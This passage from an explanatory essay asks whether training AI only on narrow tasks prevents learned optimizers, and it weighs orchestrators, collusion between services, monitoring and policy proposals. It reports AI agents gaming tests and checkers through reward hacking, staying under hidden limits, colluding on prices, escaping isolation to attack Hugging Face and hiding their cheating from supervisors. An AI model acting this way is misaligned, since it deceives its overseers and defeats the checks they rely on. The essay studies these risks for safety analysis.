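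Since there may be no clear moment of arrival, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching the network for signs, mainly whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Overseers could also track the hardest tasks that groups complete, how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents are forming a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information. But a collection of services working exactly as Drexler hopes would also show the main sign, because the third premise requires it to do what a general system does. Overseers can therefore use the signs to decide when to look more closely, but not to determine whether the network is pursuing a bad objective.

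### An orchestrator trained on results

A learned optimizer is most likely to reappear in the orchestrator, which has to handle every kind of job. Developers can avoid this by writing the orchestrator as a fixed program, but researchers now often train it. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, which treats the frozen agents that carry out the work as part of its environment. The orchestrator earns more reward for good results and for complete, workable plans, and less for expensive plans. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) tests an orchestrator on mathematics, programming, question answering, tool use and planning. It also describes an earlier system, Conductor, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write subtasks and assign each one to a worker.

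In the toy model's worked example, splitting the work among eight services kept each one below 100 instances, the threshold at which training begins to favour search. But a job might need any combination of the eight services, and there are 255 combinations, even ignoring the order of the steps. If each combination needs its own plan, the orchestrator is well above the threshold. If most jobs follow a dozen common patterns, a few rules may be enough, and training is less likely to produce search.

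An orchestrator trained this way would meet the definition of a learned optimizer if it predicted the results of several plans and chose among them by a standard represented inside it. Broad training makes this more likely but not certain, since an orchestrator could instead learn simple associations, such as sending contracts to the legal service. *E³-Orch* does compare alternative plans during training, by branching from the same point and scoring each branch, but the base optimizer performs that search and uses the scores to adjust the orchestrator. Researchers would have to examine the finished orchestrator's internals, as they did with the Sokoban network, to find out whether it also searches.

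A learned optimizer in this position could do more harm than one inside a single service. Unlike the Sokoban planner, which only moves boxes, an orchestrator can act through every service it calls and has to predict what each will do. Suppose it is rewarded when a checking service approves a contract review. It might learn to pick the drafting service whose mistakes the checker usually misses. Both services would work exactly as before, so testing either one would not reveal what the orchestrator had learned.

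Developers could train the orchestrator to imitate good plans instead of rewarding it for results. *AOrchestra* (2026) does this by fine-tuning a model on expert examples of delegation. This removes the direct reward for finding plans that work, but Leela's network learned to look ahead while training to predict the results of a search, so a model that imitates a good planner may also learn to plan. Developers could also restrict each orchestrator to one kind of task, such as financial reports or factories, but something would then have to choose between them and handle jobs that need both.

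Some orchestrators also complete many tasks themselves. In *Uno-Orchestra* (2026), a single trained model decides whether to answer a request directly or split it up and delegate the parts. Delegating only the harder requests saves money, but it requires an orchestrator with broad abilities. A collection built around such a model would contain the kind of general system the developer was trying to avoid, even if every other service were narrow.

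### Training the whole assembly together

Developers might go further and train the services and the orchestrator together to improve the final result. The training would then cover the full variety of jobs and select the whole assembly as one model. That model could be a learned optimizer even if no single service were. For example, one service might come to propose plans, another to predict their results and another to rank them.

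This would meet the definition of a learned optimizer only if training had produced the search. In the solvent factory, engineers set up the services that propose and score layouts, so their assembly is an optimizer by design. They know where the search takes place and can limit what it considers. But if they trained the scoring service, its standard is learned and may be wrong.

Joint training also weakens the separation between services. A service trained to improve the whole system's performance may learn about matters outside its own task, and training doesn't reward keeping its messages readable if another format works better for the receiving service. Freezing the services, as *E³-Orch* does, avoids both problems, but the services then can't adapt to one another.

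People can also assemble an agent without further training. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals. They warn that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The resulting agent would not be a learned optimizer, because the user supplied the goal and the loop, but it could be just as dangerous. Restricting how the services are trained would not prevent this.

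### Outcomes that no service represents

A group of agents can also produce a harmful result that none of its members represents as a goal. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to corporations, whose aims can differ from those of the people in them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a process called agentic alignment drift, in which every agent faithfully pursues the goal it was given but the group settles into collusion. Auditing each agent separately would miss the collusion.

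Pricing is the clearest example. Suppose two rival shops each use a pricing service. If both charge $10 for a product, each shop earns $40 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it earns $60 that day, but if both charge $9, each earns only $30. Suppose also that each service has learned that its rival matches any cut the next day and keeps the lower price. Over the first three days, a shop that cuts its price earns $120, the same as if it had stayed at $10, and after that it earns $10 a day less. Both services therefore keep the price at $10, and customers pay more than they would if the shops competed. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to do this by observing the market, without communicating.

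These services don't have to be learned optimizers, since each could look up its price in a table that covers every combination of recent prices. The pair isn't a learned optimizer either, because nothing in it compares possible outcomes for the two shops and selects high prices for both.

Collusion between pricing services is a separate hazard from learned optimizers, and task restriction does little about it. A pricing service is already about as narrow as a useful service can be, and collusion harms customers just as much when it involves no search. Preventing it requires testing how services behave together or restricting what each can observe.

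### Why separate services may be easier to control

Dividing work among services also has safety advantages. Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of his 2019 report, describes a project divided much as in the solvent factory. Separate systems propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the work, while people choose which plan to follow, so no system approves a plan it wrote.

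This arrangement can be safer than any of its parts. Suppose each of five checkers has a 60 per cent chance of finding a flaw that someone has hidden in a plan. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is only about 1 per cent. But if they are copies of the same model, they may all miss it almost 40 per cent of the time. Services trained separately on different data are more likely to make different mistakes, so task restriction could make checking more reliable. Services adapted from one general model would lose much of this benefit.

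Separate services also exchange messages, which people can record and inspect more easily than the activity inside a neural network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may therefore be easier to govern than a single general one. They propose a controlled market where agents trade services. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking a high-risk task, it would deposit money that it would lose if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. It would also pay for harm to shared resources, such as filling a common database with near-duplicates.

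Other rules would limit what agents can do together. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to call one with access to data. If transactions between agents suddenly increased, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market. Tomašev and colleagues add three more layers of defence to these market rules: minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring of the network, and outside regulation. They hope the layers will fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses.

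They also acknowledge several weaknesses. The market is valuable only if it can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets it do so could also let it cause harm. Agents may learn to stay just below a known limit, so the limits have to be hidden and change over time. Agents may also act too quickly for people to check them. A further problem is that financial penalties influence an agent only if money matters to its learned objective. Otherwise, the owner pays and the agent has no reason to change, though the penalty might still persuade the owner to choose a safer agent.

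### Whether narrow services would collude

Checks between services fail if the services cooperate against the people who rely on them. Bengio and colleagues think a narrow system is unlikely to have the general knowledge it would need to escape human control. If its developers choose a subject that excludes skills such as persuasion and hacking, they can be confident that it will not escape by itself. But if narrow systems are agents that try to preserve themselves, those with complementary skills might collude. For example, one might be able to find weaknesses in computer systems, and another might be able to persuade an employee to grant access.

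This concern depends partly on the second premise. A service with no goal beyond its current task has no reason to conspire. To conspire, it would also have to know that the other service exists, what it can do and how to reach it. Narrow training might teach a service none of this, but an orchestrator would need to know most of it to do its job.

Drexler argues that collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they have similar histories and goals, and when they can communicate freely and observe one another's choices over many rounds. In his view, developers can make collusion hard to sustain by using many different systems with opposing goals and limited communication, especially if a single honest critic can expose the scheme. He points out that developers have practical reasons to do this anyway, since varied critics find more mistakes and limited communication makes a system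 easier to maintain.

Drexler concludes that the services' different skills make it harder for them to agree on a scheme, while Bengio and colleagues conclude that those differences are what would make a scheme worthwhile. Both may be right, in which case successful collusion would be rarer among specialists than among copies of one general model, but would add more to what each could do alone.

A common objection to Drexler's approach is that systems much more capable than people could cooperate in ways their designers had not foreseen. Some critics add that a system built to detect deception has to think about deception and other minds. This is a particular problem for task restriction, because Hubinger and colleagues expect systems that reason about optimizers to be more likely to become optimizers. A developer could reduce this risk by giving each checker something simple to verify, such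 as whether a bridge design can bear its load, so that it doesn't have to consider why the design might be wrong.

### When good solvers work badly together

Services also have to cooperate well enough to do their jobs. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. Two copies of a model received the same maze with different squares hidden, so each saw about half of the map and together they had all of it. The copies had to agree on every move in conversation, with no set format for their messages. For comparison, one copy also received both halves of the map.

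Almost every model did worse with its partner than alone, including many that solved the mazes well by themselves. In one conversation, one copy gave positions as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. The start and the goal were on the diagonal, where the order makes no difference, so the mismatch went undetected at first. Each copy's convention was reasonable, and the error came from combining them. Services that each pass their own tests could fail in the same way if one reports temperatures in Celsius and another expects Fahrenheit.

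Models that had learned from the outputs of larger ones lost the most. Companies often make cheap specialists this way, so those specialists may have the same weakness. However, all the models tested were general language models, and a fixed message format would prevent many of their mistakes. Davidson and colleagues also found a simpler remedy. Much of the gap disappeared when a stronger model wrote the first few messages before a weaker one took over. In a collection of services, that again means relying on a more capable model to organise the others.

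### What groups of general agents have done

Collusion would also be harder if agents cooperated poorly, but developers cannot count on that. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. They shared information and divided up large projects aimed at cheating the evaluation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to learn something useful to the group, and together the agents achieved things that none could have done alone.

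These were general models, so the incident applies to narrow services only by analogy. It is most relevant to Drexler's conditions. The agents had similar abilities and a common aim, and once they found a way to communicate, their large number did not stop them, because their projects did not need every agent to take part. Unlike the two pricing services, they wrote down their aim and compared ways to reach it. The group was not a learned optimizer, since that term refers to a single trained model, but it had many of the properties that make one dangerous.

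Bad behaviour can also spread without a common plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could report the fault or break the rules by writing code to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

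In another experiment, a separate AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, where nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. Agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked better, but mainly before any cheat in the record had been accepted. Among agents given the same warning, 20 per cent cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label and 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted". Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

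Vaid's agents were also general models, and how well the analogy holds depends on what a service can read. A service that receives the composition of an alloy and returns a corrosion rate cannot copy another service's cheating, but a coding service adapted from a language model could if it saw other services' work. Limiting what passes between services may help. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had not seen one. The figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

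## Who would adopt a costly restriction

Whether developers would restrict their training tasks depends mainly on how much worse or more expensive narrow services are than a general system. If the services are cheaper and just as good, developers will choose them anyway. If they cost a little more, a careful developer might pay the difference. If they are much worse, a developer who adopts them alone will lose customers to rivals, so the restriction is likely to last only if it binds every developer. The comparison varies from job to job, so all three situations could exist at once.

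### Where narrow services cost less

Developers already build excellent narrow systems from scratch for protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, without being required to. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, expect specialized systems to outperform general ones much more widely. Their argument is about capability, not safety. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. They add that a system with limited energy can use less of it on each task as the number of tasks grows. They therefore think that a system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

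The toy model divides a training budget among instances in the same way, but it also includes search, which training builds once and the network uses on every instance. The argument from limited energy leaves out anything that tasks share. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, and many of the tasks people want AI to do are related. The theorem has a similar weakness as a guide to practice, because it covers every possible problem, including a vast number with no pattern to learn.

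Even if they are right about performance, the specialists they recommend would not be narrowly trained. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a network acquires generic knowledge by predicting parts of unlabelled data, followed by quick adaptation to each task. They also want these systems to plan with world models, and point out that planning is easier with fewer environments and goals to consider. Developers who took this advice would produce specialists with broad knowledge and a built-in ability to search. Competition can therefore lead to specialised products without making learned optimizers less likely.

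### Where the extra cost is small

A developer with a lead over its rivals can accept some delay and still stay ahead. Suppose it leads by six months, and its rivals take 12 months to build each new generation of systems. If task restriction means the developer takes 13 months per generation, its lead lasts for six generations. If it takes 16 months, the lead is gone before the second generation is finished. Even the longer delay is acceptable once under Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness, but the delay would recur with every generation.

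Changes to liability law could offset a small difference in cost. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if nobody proves the developers were careless. Systems that lack one of the three properties could qualify for ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault. A system would count as narrow only if its developers had specifically designed and trained it for "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations".

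Suppose a general system costs $100 million a year to run and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. Narrow services could do the same work for $110 million a year without this risk. If victims can prove fault only one time in ten, the developer would pay an average of $2 million a year in damages, so the general system would still be cheaper. Under strict liability, the average would rise to $20 million, making the narrow services cheaper.

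This incentive fails when the harm costs more than a company can pay. If the developer has only $500 million, its average payment is at most $5 million a year, and the general system becomes cheaper again. Aguirre would make executives personally liable for gross negligence and allow judges to halt dangerous training. He also wants a licensing system, because he does not think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale risks.

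### Where a lone adopter falls behind

Narrow services are likely to struggle most with jobs that combine several subjects. If a general system can design a whole factory, while a collection of services keeps making mistakes where one service's work has to fit with another's, customers will buy the general system. If only one developer gave up general systems, it would lose this business, and the danger would remain because its rivals would still be selling them. Every developer might prefer that they all accept the restriction, but none would want to go first.

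Countries face the same problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A country that restricted only the breadth of its systems might fall behind more slowly, since it could keep improving narrow ones. Aguirre also thinks no party can easily stop alone, so governments would have to restrain their companies and then reach agreements to restrain themselves.

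A common rule could also make narrow services more competitive. Aguirre argues that limits on computation would help modular systems such as Drexler's, which may take more engineering effort than a single enormous network. In the toy model, if a rule limits each training run to 10,000 bits, a general system covering 400 instances reaches 86.6 bits per instance. Eight services covering 50 instances each can all use the full 10,000 bits, which gives them 200 bits per instance without any search. They use eight times as much training in total, but they perform better, and the rule stops rivals from overtaking them by training a bigger general model.

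The result depends on what the limit covers. Scher and colleagues would limit each training run separately, as in this example. Aguirre would add up all the computation behind an output, including the training of every network that contributed to it. On a job that needed all eight services, the services would have to share the 10,000 bits and would be back to 25 bits per instance. His method makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting up a dangerous system, but it also removes the advantage of separate services on combined jobs, where that advantage is most needed.

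### Whether one general model would be safer

A rule favouring narrow services is worth the lost competitiveness only if those services are safer, and there is a reasonable argument that they are not. Researchers do not fully understand even the Sokoban network, which plays a single game. They would have to repeat that kind of study for thousands of separately trained services, and again after every upgrade. If developers instead concentrated on one general model, researchers could study the same network for years, and a correction would reach every customer at once.

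Broad knowledge may also help a system do what people intend. A general model would have learned that a steady grid frequency is no use to a town without power, which a planner trained only in a simulator might never learn. Aguirre points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough for public roads, even though driving seems to be a narrow task. Although he opposes building more powerful general agents, he thought the language models of early 2025 had enough common sense to avoid foolish moral mistakes but were not yet capable of elaborate deception, a combination he called something of a sweet spot.

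But knowing what people want does not make a model do it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. General knowledge helped these agents recognise the rules and conceal that they were breaking them.

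The two approaches also fail differently. Suppose that 1,000 separately trained services each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, independent of the others. On average ten will be faulty, and at least one almost certainly will be. A general model doing all 1,000 jobs might also have a 1 per cent chance of such a fault, which would affect every job. The average number of affected jobs is ten either way. If one faulty service could cause a catastrophe by itself, the general model is much safer, because it probably has no such fault. The separate services are safer if a catastrophe would require many of them to be faulty at once. Thorough study might reduce the general model's chance of a fault well below 1 per cent, but a model that does 1,000 jobs also has many more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

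This makes the case for narrow services strongest where each one can do only limited damage.

### What current proposals would allow

Most policy proposals that favour narrow AI limit what a finished system can do, not the range of tasks it trains on. Aguirre sorts systems by how many of his three properties they are strong in. Developers could train a system strong in only one property without notifying anyone, though they might need approval to release it. They would have to register a system strong in two before training it, and before releasing it they would need independent audits and an approved argument that the risk of major harm is low. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began. Any such system that used more than 10²⁷ calculations in training would be prohibited until an international agreement raised the limit.

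AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, so its developers could train it freely. A trading agent that matched human experts would be highly autonomous and intelligent, so it would have to be registered and audited even though it works in one field. This is sensible, given what an agent that plans trades could learn to do. Aguirre would also apply stricter rules to an expert system for virology, even a narrow one that takes no actions, because the knowledge itself is dangerous.

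His proposal lets developers train broadly. He expects that a developer with a fixed computing budget might spend half of it on general pretraining and the rest on a narrower range of tasks. The resulting system would have general ability close to a person's and superhuman skill in those tasks. Under the 2019 argument, the general pretraining alone could produce a learned optimizer.

Bengio and colleagues think people might operate narrow agents safely if limits on their abilities made the risk of losing control small enough. Developers could make an agent narrow by training it on limited data or on a general model's outputs. They could then restrict its actions to its own field, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. An AI without goals of its own would also estimate how likely each proposed action was to cause harm and block any above a set level of risk.

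For a grid planner, such a guardrail could predict a blackout and prevent it. But Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and it would need broad knowledge to recognise harm outside the agent's field. Narrow agents protected this way would therefore rely on a general model. That would defeat the purpose of restricting their training unless developers can build a general predictor that does not become a learned optimizer.

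The main proposals from AI companies in November 2026 would restrict speed and capability, and do not favour narrow systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would let developers pass those limits only with adequate safeguards. A company could comply with all these measures while building only general models.

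### How a rule could define breadth

A rule that treats narrow systems differently needs a way to identify them, and the simplest is to ask what a system is for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². A technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe", though the United States or China could veto them. The body would judge each use without a general definition of a narrow system.

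Many narrow systems would not need an exception. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. The specialised models with 1 billion weights discussed earlier each took about 1.2 × 10²¹ calculations, roughly an eighth of the level at which the treaty would require approval. But a small general model could also stay below that level. Scher and colleagues would rather base the limits on a system's abilities, but they use computation because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

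Once a model exists, regulators can test what it does. The European Union's AI Act applies special obligations to general-purpose models, which it defines partly as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough threshold of 10²³ calculations for models that generate language, but a model's abilities can override it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model above the threshold that is not general-purpose because it is competent only at transcribing speech. The law firm Freshfields points out that a model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it does many tasks well.

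Regulators still need to decide how many tasks are enough and which ones count as distinct. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, addresses this problem. A paper on the same framework, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, describes tests in four areas: attention; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The framework combines the results into one score for generality. The score is more informative than a count of tasks, since a model could pass 50 tests that all require the same skill.

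Such tests can miss abilities that a model does not display. A general model trained to refuse every request that is not about contracts would appear narrow, but a little further training might bring back its other abilities, as it partly did in Michaud and colleagues' networks. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that partly addresses this problem. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and includes systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary contains no separate exemption for narrow AI, and a system limited to a single field would still be illegal if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced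 the bill, and Axios considered its level of support unclear.

Inspectors could check for task restriction, as Hubinger and colleagues described it, only by testing the training data. The draft treaty would allow this by requiring developers to give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for any training run above 10²² calculations. Aguirre also describes chips that could produce cryptographic proof of which data and code went into a model, so inspectors would not have to take the developer's word for it.

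Inspectors could check random samples of the training data, since they could not read trillions of words. If 1 per cent of the documents in a chemistry collection were about other subjects, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. If only one document in 10,000 were about another subject, a sample of that size would miss them all about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors would also need the history of any model the developer started from, since a service trained only on contracts may have started with a general model's weights. They would need the same history for a general model that wrote the training examples. Aguirre already counts the larger model's computation in such cases, and a rule about data could count its training data too.

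The hardest part would be deciding how much variety to allow within a subject. An inspector who checked only that the training data covered a single subject would approve a collection of chess games as narrow, even though Leela's network learned to look ahead from chess alone.
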